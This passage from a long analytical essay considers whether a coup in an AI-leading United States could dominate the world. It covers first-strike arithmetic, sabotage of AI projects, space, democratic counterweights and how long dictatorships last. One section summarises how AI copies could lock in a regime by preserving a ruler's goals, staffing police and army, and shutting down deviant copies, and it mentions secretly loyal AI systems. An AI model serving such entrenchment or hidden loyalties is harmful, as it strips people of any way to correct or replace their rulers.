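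The argument depends heavily on the last condition. The costs of a rival six months behind in AI would soon fall too, so the ratio would stay inverted only if the lead were much longer or progress much faster. Cheap engineering also wouldn't stop seawater from hiding submarines. Pimpale grants that satellites would reveal them only intermittently, and that following them would take better underwater drones than today's. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could deploy enough of those drones.

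Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least confident about command systems, because AI could help an attacker break into them and outsiders can't judge how secure they are. But an attacker couldn't rehearse against the real networks without appearing to start a war. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

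How near to certainty an attacker would have to come is partly a matter of arithmetic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the value that victory must have before a first strike is worth attempting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the fixed loss from acting. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000.

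| Chance that the strike succeeds (π) | Value victory must have (V*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 11 |

Raising π from 90% to 99% makes a first strike attractive for a prize one-sixth as large. AI could therefore make one more tempting without making it safe. But the estimate of π would come from untested systems, and Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI system's assessment that it had found every Chinese weapon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also treats a race to AGI as a contest with no second strike. It assumes that the winner would dominate in every domain, which the nuclear scholars dispute.

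The type of ruler could also affect the result of the formula, because D is the damage as the decision-maker counts it. A dictator who expected to survive in a bunker and wasn't accountable for the deaths might assign a lower value to D, and a higher one to V, than an elected president would. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. A coup could remove that restraint without any change in technology, which is a reason to fear a seizure of power more than an American lead under an elected government.

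Rapid AI progress could undo much of this reassurance. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say the question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, and that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. Rivals would find it especially hard to notice a country getting better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. Nuclear forces also change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the US formally began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. Trucks and decoys are quicker to change, so states that depend entirely on submarines, such as Britain, would have fewer ways to respond.

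Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect frightened states to spread launch authority among more people or build automatic retaliation systems, both of which raise the risk of accidental war. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the argument that such automation makes retaliation more certain when warning times are short, and the objection that it makes crises less stable. States might take these steps even if the threat weren't real, because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, the impression that an adversary could find their weapons might be enough to undermine deterrence.

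Nuclear deterrence also leaves many countries unprotected. Goldstein and Salib argue that if nuclear arsenals survive, the winner of the AGI race won't "rule the world" but could win proxy wars almost at will. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's existence. Someone who seized power in Washington therefore probably couldn't conquer China or Russia, but might impose their will on countries that no other nuclear power would risk a war to save.

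### Sabotage before dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would act before any state gained a decisive strategic advantage. Under their proposal, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, states would sabotage the AI projects of any state that made a bid for AI dominance, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. If this is right, a coup in the leading country would not lead to such an advantage.

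Such a threat works only if rivals can tell when to carry it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, and that governments will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Pimpale adds that sabotage helps only if it comes before the leader has trained highly capable systems, and that attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars.

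A coup would give rivals a clearer signal than an advance in AI software would. A foreign government that had tolerated an American lead might see tanks in Washington and decide that it couldn't tolerate a junta having that lead. But an attack would mean striking a nuclear power while nobody was sure who commanded the arsenal. A president who removed checks on presidential power over several years would give no such signal, and a project director whose AI systems were secretly loyal to them would give none until it was too late.

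### Space

In his Forethought article on economic growth, Davidson also considers unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country had 90% of world output because it was far ahead in technology. Other countries would eventually catch up once technology reached its limits. But if the leader had meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, its temporary lead would have become permanent.

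Space could create dominance, rather than just preserve it, only if the race for its resources had a winner-takes-all element. Otherwise, a country with 60% of world output might end up with about 60% of the new resources. Davidson leaves open which is more likely. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggests that a weaker power could overtake the leader by being first to build solar collectors around the sun. Another commenter doubts that settling space would favour a single actor, because it is hard to send power and data between planets.

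The United States already has a large lead in space. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the US leads in number of launches, mass carried to orbit and satellite count. A podcast episode from Forethought (2026), with Davidson and the former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack, discusses why SpaceX could give the US around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. That would be far larger than the American share of AI compute. Because so much of this capacity belongs to one company, a usurper would need to control relatively few people to control most access to orbit.

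A 99% share of launches lasts only until other countries build comparable rockets. To keep its gains, the first mover would have to stop them, which Parrack and Davidson discuss as "pulling up the ladder". It might be able to do this with interceptors in orbit, which the US plans for its Golden Dome missile defence. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites, so the first mover would have to protect its installations on Earth and survive any nuclear threat that its blockade provoked. Parrack expects the US to build the capability for space dominance but not to use it. That forecast is about a government under roughly its present constraints, so it is weak evidence of what a junta would do.

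If nobody blocked access to space, the leading country would need advantages that grew by themselves. Possibilities raised in the episode include scarce orbital positions, experience with space robots, and factories that use material already in space. International law offers limited protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but The Space Review describes the legal principles as often unclear. China and Russia have declined to sign the American-backed Artemis Accords and are planning their own lunar research station.

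### Whether a regime fresh from a coup could project force

All of this assumes that the usurpers can use what they have taken, but new rulers usually face other problems first. Officers who stayed neutral during the coup may be waiting for a chance to reverse it, troops have to guard cities, and foreign governments may freeze assets or stop trade.

Some seizures of power have been followed by military domination abroad, and others by retreat or military setbacks. Napoleon took power in a coup in November 1799, beat the Austrians at Marengo seven months later and went on to dominate much of Europe, but he had inherited a large army that was already at war. The Bolsheviks gave up a huge part of the Russian Empire in 1918, partly to hold on to power at home. Iran's revolutionaries began purging the Shah's officer corps in 1979, and Iraq invaded the next year. Officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship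 in 1974 largely to get out of its African wars. That same year the Greek junta, in power since 1967, backed a coup in Cyprus. Turkey invaded, and the junta collapsed within days.

The political scientist Stephen Walt, in *Revolution and War* (1996), argues that revolutions make war more likely because the new regime and its neighbours each misjudge how hostile and how vulnerable the other is. Jeff Colgan's *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013) finds that leaders who come to power through revolution start more military disputes than other leaders do. He counts only leaders who set out to transform their societies, which excludes many ordinary coup leaders. Most coups have also happened in poor countries with little military reach beyond their neighbours, so past cases, whether aggressive or cautious, are not close precedents for a takeover of the United States.

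AI could remove the most important of these restraints. If the usurpers already controlled automated forces, they would have few officers to purge and could patrol the capital with drones instead of bringing soldiers home from abroad. A coup carried out earlier, with human forces, would face all the old difficulties. The new regime could also run out of time, because the United States leads China in AI by only months. If the regime spent its first year putting down unrest, replacing researchers who had left and finding new suppliers of chip-making machines, it could lose that lead before using it to build any weapons. The danger to other countries is therefore greatest if a seizure comes after the armed forces are automated, or if AI progress is so fast by then that a few months are enough to turn the lead into weapons.

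## What the world would lose if the leading democracy fell

A junta in Washington could do serious harm abroad without fighting a foreign war. The US accounts for about half of the main democracies' combined economic output, so if it became a dictatorship, the remaining democracies would be much weaker as a group and would face another powerful autocracy.

### What a counterweight does

A strong democracy can stop autocracies from crushing weaker democracies. After Napoleon's defeat, the conservative monarchies of the Holy Alliance put down liberal revolts in Naples, Piedmont, Spain, Poland and Hungary. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, notes one exception, Belgium, which survived in the 1830s because Britain intervened to protect it. The United States now gives similar protection to Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies.

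Democracies can also attach conditions to their money and markets. In 1990 the US, Britain and France announced that they would tie economic aid to democratisation and human rights, and the European Union requires its members to be democracies. Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) describes how quickly many rulers adjusted. Sub-Saharan Africa had 29 states with a single legal party in 1989 and none in 1994. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's longtime leader, explained why it was wise to liberalise early: "When you see your neighbor being shaved, you should wet your beard." Many of these governments were also bankrupt and had lost their Cold War subsidies, so aid conditions were only one of several pressures.

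People who oppose dictators at home need money, publicity and sometimes refuge. American spending on democracy programmes grew from almost nothing in the early 1980s to $700 million around 2000. Levitsky and Way also credit human rights groups and election observers, whose reports of abuses often led Western governments to punish the rulers responsible. Refuge costs less, and small countries can offer it. After Belarus's disputed election in 2020, the opposition candidate Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya fled to Lithuania. But Lithuania borders Belarus and relies on NATO for its defence, so American protection helped make even her refuge possible.

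Control of key technology lets democracies slow an autocracy's progress without fighting. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have not caught up because they are short of chips, and that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in these measures. If they work as well as it believes, a usurper could use them to deny chips to democracies instead.

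A successful democracy also persuades people elsewhere that democracy works. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky calls this effect emulation in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a published exchange about his book *Aftershocks*. He thinks emulation was the main cause of democracy's spread after the First World War, since the US did little to promote its system in Europe. In the 1930s the Depression discredited American democracy, and Germany's recovery won admirers for fascism.

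A new American dictatorship might simply stop supporting other democracies, or it might give the aid, weapons and export licences they once received to friendly dictators. The second would be much worse, because other democracies could try to make up for lost American support but would find it hard to withstand American hostility.

### Evidence that great powers shape other governments

In *From Shocks to Waves*, Gunitsky (2014) tries to measure how far great powers influence the way other countries are governed. He argues that sudden changes in the balance of power among leading states, which he calls hegemonic shocks, drove the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. A rising power can impose its system by force, reward countries that adopt it, or inspire imitators by succeeding.

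In *Robustness Checks*, the article's statistical supplement, Gunitsky runs regressions on about 7,100 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1900 and 2000. They relate a country's democracy score, from −10 to +10, to the yearly change in the American share of the leading states' combined power, controlling for income, growth, the country's past regimes and how democratic its neighbours are.

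In one version the coefficient is 2.56, with a standard error of 0.70. If the American share rose by ten percentage points in a year, other countries would score about a quarter of a point higher on average. That is equivalent to one country in forty moving ten points, which can be enough to turn a dictatorship into a democracy. In another version, a ten-percentage-point gain over five years has a similar effect. The same gain by the Soviet Union lowers the average score by about half a point, and by Nazi Germany by about 0.6, though the German figure comes from only 521 observations. These effects are in the direction Gunitsky predicts, but they are modest.

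Gunitsky's work also concerns something slightly different from a coup, because he measures gains and losses of power, and a coup would change the American regime while leaving most of the country's power in place. The nearest precedent is the end of the Cold War, which his critics find the hardest case to fit to his theory. Kyle Lascurettes, a participant in the roundtable, points out that the Soviet Union still scored above the United States on Gunitsky's measure of power in the mid-1980s. Most of its decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments in Eastern Europe had begun to fall. Gunitsky accepts that reforms inside the Soviet Union may have caused the shock.

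This weakens the claim that a loss of power drives regime change, but it makes the case more relevant to a coup, because a political change inside one superpower brought down governments that relied on it. The comparison is limited because the threat of Soviet troops had kept several of those governments in office, while few democracies today depend on American troops to keep their own citizens from overthrowing them.

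Boix covers a longer period, using data on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. He mainly studies whether countries become more democratic as they get richer, and finds that they do, but that the effect depends on which great powers dominate the world at the time. He sorts the years since 1800 into four types of international order and estimates the effect of income in each. The last column below converts his coefficients into the effect of doubling a country's income on a democracy score from 0 to 1.

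| International order | Years | Effect of doubling income |
|---|---|---|
| All great powers are democracies | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | +0.12 |
| Democratic and authoritarian powers lead opposing blocs | 1933–1990 | +0.07 |
| Alliances mix democracies and autocracies | 1849–1917 | +0.06 |
| Authoritarian powers dominate | 1800–1848 | −0.02 |

Boix attributes the pattern to what great powers want from weaker countries. An authoritarian power prefers dictators as clients, partly because a neighbouring democracy might encourage the authoritarian power's own subjects to revolt. A democratic power without serious rivals is free to support democracy. Boix also finds that Soviet occupation lowered a country's score by almost 0.2, whatever its income.

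China is an authoritarian great power, so the all-democratic order of the 1990s has already ended. If the world now resembles the second row, a coup in Washington could move it to the fourth, because no democratic great power would remain. On Boix's figures, that would be a larger loss than the end of the 1990s order brought. But the fourth row describes the early nineteenth century, when hardly any country was democratic and for which Boix has only a few dozen observations. The members of the Holy Alliance also worked together, whereas an American junta might be China's rival.

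Levitsky and Way look more closely at how outside pressure works. They follow the 35 countries that held competitive elections between 1990 and 1995 in which the government cheated or abused its position. By 2008, 15 of them had become democracies. In 10, new rulers who were no more democratic had taken power, and in the other 10 the old rulers or their chosen successors were still in office.

Two kinds of Western influence could explain the difference. "Leverage" is how vulnerable a government is to outside pressure, and "linkage" is how many ties of trade, travel, education, media and diplomacy its country has with the US and the EU. In an earlier article, *International Linkage and Democratization* (2005), Levitsky and Way concluded that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid were rarely enough by themselves, and that linkage contributed more consistently. Linkage matters because abuses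 get noticed abroad and more people at home, including some in the government, would suffer if the country became isolated.

The later results fit this well. In *The Dynamics of Competitive Authoritarianism in Low-Linkage Regions* (2012), which summarizes part of their book, Levitsky and Way report that 18 of 22 countries with weaker ties to the West remained undemocratic through 2008. Of the other 13 countries, 11 became democracies.

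Countries with strong ties to the West were often close to it and may have had other advantages, so those ties can't fully explain why they democratised. Levitsky and Way reply that some of them, such as Guyana and Romania, democratised despite poor conditions at home. The more important limit in applying this evidence to a coup in Washington is that "the West" includes Europe. Five of the six Eastern European countries in the study became democracies, and much of the attraction there was EU membership, which would still be available if US democracy fell.

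### When American power hurt democracy or wasn't needed

The strongest democracy has often supported dictators, and Boix expects it to do so whenever it has an authoritarian rival. In a poor country with deep social divisions, free elections might bring in a revolutionary government that might side with the rival, so a reliable dictator looks safer. Boix uses this reasoning to explain American policy in Latin America and South Asia during the Cold War. In richer countries, where democracy was more likely to last, the US was more willing to support it, as it did in Southern Europe in the 1970s and in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1980s.

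His data on alliances support this. Democracies allied with the United States broke down less often than others, except during the Cold War, when they broke down more often. Between the world wars, three-quarters of countries with incomes above $3,000 were democratic, but during the Cold War fewer than half were. The share rose to about 60% soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Declassified CIA and KGB records also support this, since democracy declined about as much after American interventions as after Soviet ones.

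The US again has a strong authoritarian rival. A healthy American democracy competing with China might support dictators in poor countries for the same reasons it did during the Cold War. A coup would therefore probably remove a counterweight to autocracy more like the US of 1975 than the US of 1995.

Even in the 1990s, American and European pressure had large gaps. Levitsky and Way (2020) write that nearly every government then found the consequences of open dictatorship too severe, except a handful, usually those with nuclear weapons, oil or huge domestic markets. Their 2010 book adds that Western governments paid attention mainly to elections, so rulers learned to hold elections and cheat. Eduard Shevardnadze, then president of Georgia, predicted that Westerners would "make a fuss" about fraud for a few days and then calm down.

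Democracies created under outside pressure can also be fragile. Gunitsky finds that each democratic wave spread too far and partly collapsed, as the great power lost interest and early enthusiasm faded in countries with weak institutions. In Afghanistan, an extreme recent case, the US spent 20 years supporting an elected government, which fell in 2021 while American troops were still leaving.

Established democracies, by contrast, have mostly survived. Boix counts 53 democracies in 1960, of which 45 were still democratic in 1990. Seven of the eight that failed did so within eight years of independence. India, which was outside the American alliance system, was a democracy for all but two years of that 1960–1990 period. Freedom House's annual survey, *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), reports that 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 have kept that rating through two decades of global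 decline in freedom.

These figures can't show how the same countries would have done without the US, because many of them had its military protection. But they suggest that a coup in Washington wouldn't set off a rapid collapse of democracy in places like Denmark or New Zealand. Those with the most to lose are new democracies, people trying to create one, and democracies that a stronger neighbour would like to control.

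### How much of the counterweight is left in 2026

The United States has already given up part of this role without a coup. Freedom House reports that in 2025 the US government cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes, began to disengage from international organisations and refrained from condemning fraudulent elections. European governments had also sharply reduced their funding for democracy abroad. HeraldNet's *It's a free country* reports that the US had been the world's largest bilateral donor and that the cuts affected Freedom House itself. Freedom House has a stake in the policy it criticises, although no government money pays for its survey.

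American democracy has also become a less attractive example, though the main ratings disagree about how much it has declined. Freedom House gives the US 81 points out of 100, 3 fewer than a year earlier and 12 fewer than in 2005. This is the lowest American score since the scale began in 2002 and puts the country level with South Africa (L'Orient Today, *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*, 2026). On the V-Dem Institute's Liberal Democracy Index, the American score fell by 24% in a single year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 (*US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*).

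Freedom House's 3-point fall is less than 4% of the previous score. It differs from V-Dem's result partly because the two organisations count different things. V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive, which weakened most in 2025. Freedom House adds up 25 ratings of political rights and civil liberties, most of which can't have changed much if the total fell by only 3. Nord and colleagues put American democracy as a whole back at its 1965 level.

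Nord and colleagues also calculate a world average in which larger economies count for more, as a rough measure of how much economic power democracies hold. It has fallen by more than 36% since its peak in 2000, to its lowest level in over 50 years. The American decline explains the sharp drop in 2025, but the average was already falling before then.

A coup in 2026 would destroy less than one in 2000 would have, because the US already does little to fund opposition groups abroad or punish stolen elections. Its military protection and control over advanced chips have survived better. Of all these forms of influence, a usurper could most easily turn those two against other democracies, so the change since 2000 does little to reduce the danger of American hostility.

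American voters can also still replace the government that made the cuts, and the next government could restore the money. A regime that had seized power would remove that possibility for as long as it lasted. This adds less to the loss if the money was unlikely to be restored anyway, as it would be if both American parties have lost interest in supporting democracy abroad.

### Who could take over

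The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia have enough money to do much more. The average EU country scores 90 on Freedom House's scale, well above the US, but Nord and colleagues find that democracy is declining in seven EU countries and Britain. India would add the most people and a large army, but it is a doubtful defender of democracy because Freedom House downgraded it to Partly Free in 2020 and Nord and colleagues classify it as an autocracy.

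These countries could take over some tasks quickly. They already receive exiles, and replacing American democracy programmes would cost little next to their budgets. The EU's offer of membership has probably done more for democracy than any other condition a foreign power has set, though it can only work for countries in or near Europe.

Military protection would be much harder to replace. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but their governments would have to convince Russia or China that they would risk their own cities to defend Estonia or Japan. Britain's submarines also carry missiles that the US builds and helps to maintain. South Korea and Japan could develop their own nuclear weapons, but they would be vulnerable while doing so.

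The other democracies' best leverage over a junta would be chips, because TSMC, ASML and companies in Japan and South Korea could refuse to supply it. That could slow its AI projects, though it would keep the large stock of chips already in American data centres.

This bargaining position partly depends on American goodwill. Taiwan relies on the US to deter a Chinese invasion, and a junta could threaten to withdraw that protection or offer Taiwan to Beijing in a deal. ASML builds its most advanced machines with light sources from its California subsidiary, so cutting off trade would hurt both sides.

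None of these countries has a laboratory at the frontier of AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment mainly proposed that they trade computing power for access to AI models. A country would let an American AI company build a large data centre on its territory, ideally a gigawatt within one or two years, and the company would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as in the US. Leicht prefers agreements with companies to agreements with Washington, because the US government can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. Washington brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain, for example. The companies would also have a reason to lobby against any later attempt to restrict exports.

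Leicht's plan to put data centres in other democracies is meant for a world in which the American government still listens to American companies. A junta that controlled the laboratories could ignore their contracts. The host countries would still have the buildings and the chips, and perhaps copies of the models running on them. They might also attract researchers who had left the US, as Britain and America gained physicists who fled Germany in the 1930s. This is the strongest argument for the plan, though the copied models would soon be obsolete if AI progress were very fast.

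Tom Reed, the interviewer, asked about building an open model that stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Leicht objected that the US government would see it as a security risk and a commercial threat. He also doubted it would help, since a country worried about a lead of a few months would still be a few months behind. And a developer that kept up by learning from the leader's models would fall further behind if the leader stopped selling them abroad, as a usurper might.

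The remaining option is to build a frontier laboratory together. Leicht roughly estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years, shared among European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. He thinks they could afford it, at about 0.4% of their combined output each year, but that no finance ministry would agree to it now, because there is no clear way to earn the money back and the US could press the participants to stop. A coup would probably change the ministries' minds, but if AI were advancing fast enough for a coup to endanger the whole world, a four-year project would finish too late.

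## Whether a dictatorship lasts longer without outside rivals

A dictatorship in Washington would do less harm if it soon collapsed, and most dictatorships have not lasted long. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) traced the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and found that the median regime lasted 14 years. They count a regime as continuing for as long as the same kind of group picks the leaders under the same basic rules, so Iran's monarchy and its Islamic Republic are two regimes, though no democracy came between them.

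Coups usually produce regimes run by a single strongman or a group of officers, and these had a median life of only eight years. Military regimes failed at about 13% a year, compared with about 2% for monarchies. On this record, a regime fresh from a coup should fall sooner than a party or royal family that has ruled for decades. The belief that a seizure of power in a frontier AI country would last longer rests instead on the argument that a regime with worldwide reach would escape the pressures that brought earlier dictatorships down.

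### Caplan's dilemma

The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter about the regimes of Stalin, Hitler and Mao and the chance that a similar regime could return and last permanently. In his account, these regimes stood apart because they aimed to remake human nature. People resist this, so the regimes needed terror on a huge scale, far more than staying in power required.

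Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China did not stay totalitarian for long. Hitler's regime lost a world war within 13 years of taking power. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. In a 2005 preview of the chapter on the economics site Econlib, Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or these cases were a lucky accident.

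Caplan's answer depends on succession. The founders were fanatics, and a regime stays totalitarian only if their successors are fanatics too. One way to keep the next generation committed is to isolate it from the outside world, but a country that does this misses out on foreign science and trade and falls dangerously behind its rivals. If the regime opens up instead, its future leaders see how people live in richer and freer countries and stop believing in the cause. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its elite would have no better country to visit. Caplan therefore saw danger both in technology that solves the succession problem and in movement towards world government. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last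 for a thousand more, though he acknowledged that this involved guesswork.

People harmed by a world government would also have no other country to move to, so they could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute points out. Emigrants deprive a dictatorship of workers and show those who stay that life is better elsewhere.

The dilemma arises only when a totalitarian state coexists with countries that are not totalitarian, so several totalitarian states that divided the world between them might also escape it. Caplan's other writing further weakens the case for world control. In Econlib (2010) he argued that the Soviet Union fell because half-hearted communists like Gorbachev took over, and that a Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and kept power. In Econlib (2009) he wrote that "with strict internal security and nuclear weapons", Soviet communism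 could have lasted forever. If he is right, free neighbours endangered the Soviet regime only by softening its future leaders, and a regime that could produce ruthless successors some other way would not need to conquer anyone to survive.

### How AI could solve the succession problem

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time.

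To last, a dictatorship must first preserve its founder's goals. Written constitutions do so poorly because later readers interpret the words to suit themselves. An AI system that understood those goals could apply them to cases the founder never imagined, and the regime could store exact digital copies of the system.

Digital storage makes the copying almost perfectly reliable. Suppose a regime keeps 31 copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of flipping in any year. Once a year, a program compares the copies and restores whatever the majority contain. A bit is lost only if at least 16 copies of it flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. In a file of a trillion bits, an uncorrected error would occur about once in several hundred billion years. The calculation assumes copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them far apart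 and protect them from a shared software fault or a saboteur.

A regime that preserves its goals also needs enforcers. Copies of the AI system could staff the ministries, police and army, and check one another's work. If one behaved differently from the stored original, the others could shut it down and replace it with a fresh copy. The regime could also use a new copy for each important decision, so that no copy accumulated years of experience that might change its values. Since copies don't age, the ruler's death would not create a vacancy, and Caplan's dilemma over how to educate the heirs would disappear.

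This all depends on builders being able to make AI systems pursue the goals they are given. Error correction would also preserve any mistake in those goals, so a regime that specified them slightly wrong could be stuck with the result. A ruler's children, generals and party colleagues often hope to rule one day, so they would have good reason to sabotage a system that ruled out a successor. A junta would have to agree on whose goals to preserve, which is another reason to expect the method to suit a single ruler best.

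Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make their longest time spans conditional on the institution having most of the world's economic and military power behind it, so that it can defend itself against outsiders. The table separates the parts of the problem that require that backing from those one state could solve alone.

| How dictatorships end | What could prevent it | Could one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
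| The ruler dies and a less committed one takes over | AI systems that keep to the founder's goals | Yes |
| Insiders stage a coup | Automated forces and ministries | Yes |
| Citizens revolt | AI surveillance and policing | Yes |
| Officials see freer countries and lose faith | AI systems that do the officials' work, or no freer countries | Mostly |
| The economy and army fall behind those of rivals | Keeping pace, or absorbing the rivals | Only while it keeps pace |
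| A foreign army invades | Nuclear deterrence, or no foreign armies | Only with a reliable deterrent |

A dictatorship needs world control only against threats that come from other states' strength. Falling behind those states would be the hardest of these threats to avoid over very long periods, because a regime trying to stay unchanged would have to match every advance by competitors who were free to experiment.

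### Four communist states

The late Soviet Union fits Caplan's account well. Alexander Yakovlev, who became one of the main designers of Gorbachev's reforms, had studied at Columbia University in the 1950s and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada, where Gorbachev visited him in 1983. Both men had seen how far Soviet farms and shops lagged behind Western ones. But the Soviet economy was stagnating anyway, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the republics had their own nationalist movements, so contact with the West was one cause among several.

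East Germany is the clearest case of a dictatorship weakened by a neighbour. Around three million people had left for the West by 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop more from leaving. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way, and others at home began to march in protest. The regime collapsed within months, and East Germans voted for parties that promised quick unification with the richer West Germany. The Soviet Union's refusal to send troops was just as important, since the regime had relied on them from the beginning.

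Even in East Germany, seeing the West did not always weaken belief in the regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), using surveys of young East Germans from just before the regime fell. Those who could receive Western programmes were more satisfied with the regime, perhaps because the programmes entertained them. Emigration was probably a greater danger to the regime than Western television.

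North Korea's regime has passed from father to son twice, even though its citizens live beside a country that is, by the South Korean central bank's estimates, about thirty times richer per person. The regime accepted losses that Caplan thought a totalitarian state could not withstand, and fell so far behind that a famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. Its army, Chinese support and eventually nuclear weapons kept rivals from exploiting its weakness. Kim Jong Un has not relaxed his grip, though he reportedly went to school in Switzerland and saw a free country firsthand.

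Cuba is less closed, and its rulers have used emigration to let discontented people leave, including many of the roughly 125,000 who left through the port of Mariel in 1980. East Germany could not have done the same, because West Germany gave its emigrants citizenship and East Germany would have emptied. Cuba lost its Soviet subsidies after 1991 and its economy shrank by about a third, but Fidel Castro stayed in power until he retired in 2008 and his brother replaced him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik argues that rulers last this long by eliminating rivals inside the regime. He calls them "established autocrats", who have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them.

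The wider record of communism is mixed too. Geddes and colleagues report that of the 16 communist countries in 1988, five ceased to exist as states within a few years, Afghanistan fell to warlords, and five became democracies. In the other five, including China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba, the old regime was still in power when they wrote. China's party sent hundreds of thousands of students abroad and opened the country to trade, and its rule survived both, partly because it gave up trying to remake human nature. Caplan's dilemma therefore limits only how long a regime can stay totalitarian. A ruling party content with obedience can let its people see the outside world and still keep power.

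Rivals can even help a dictator. One of Caplan's readers, quoted on Econlib, recalls Caplan's argument that war lets rulers justify ruthless repression at home. Another reader replied to the 2005 preview that a world government would have no external enemy to blame, whereas Castro could blame the United States. People under a world dictatorship would have no other country to compare theirs with, but they would also have no foreign threat to make them rally behind their ruler.

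### How often outsiders decide the matter

Dictators lose power mainly to their own colleagues. Svolik counted 303 dictators who left office between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than natural death or a constitutional process.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
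| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The last row understates the influence of other countries. NATO aircraft helped the Libyans who overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Western conditions on aid helped bring about some of the transitions of the 1990s. But even if outsiders had been decisive in every uprising and every forced democratisation, their share would rise only to 26%. Counting foreign-backed coups, such as the one in Iran in 1953, would raise that figure further.

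Svolik's figures are for leaders, and regimes often outlive them. Dictatorships continue after the dictator's fall about half the time, according to Geddes and colleagues. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes of every type, including democracies and colonies, from 1789 to 2016. Coups and changes guided by the rulers themselves are the most common endings, but interstate war and foreign intervention are each more common than popular uprisings. Regime endings through war peaked in the Napoleonic period and around the end of the Second World War. Svolik's period begins just after the second peak, so his figures may understate how common outside conquest would be in a more violent century.

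The same data include the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled Japan from the early seventeenth century and soon severely restricted foreign trade and travel. It fell in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to force the country open. This is only one case, and the shoguns also had domestic troubles, but it illustrates Caplan's fear. A regime with no comparable power outside it might last as the Tokugawa did, with no foreign power able to force it open.

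Revolts have recently become a more important threat to autocrats. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz wrote on the politics site Good Authority that the share of autocrats ousted by revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, while coups declined. In 2010–2012, during the Arab Spring, it was one in four. Those revolts spread between countries by example, and the first to succeed was in Tunisia, another dictatorship, so neighbours can endanger a regime without being free or rich. A world regime would have no foreign examples, but unrest could still spread between its provinces.

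Rulers also lose power through their own mistakes. Daniel Treisman examined every democratisation since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) and found that deliberate choice might explain up to a third. Most of the others followed from errors, such as calling an election and losing it or starting reforms the ruler could not control. Good AI advisers might prevent many of these errors, and a national dictator could use such advisers as easily as a world dictator could.

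### What happens to the gap if AI works

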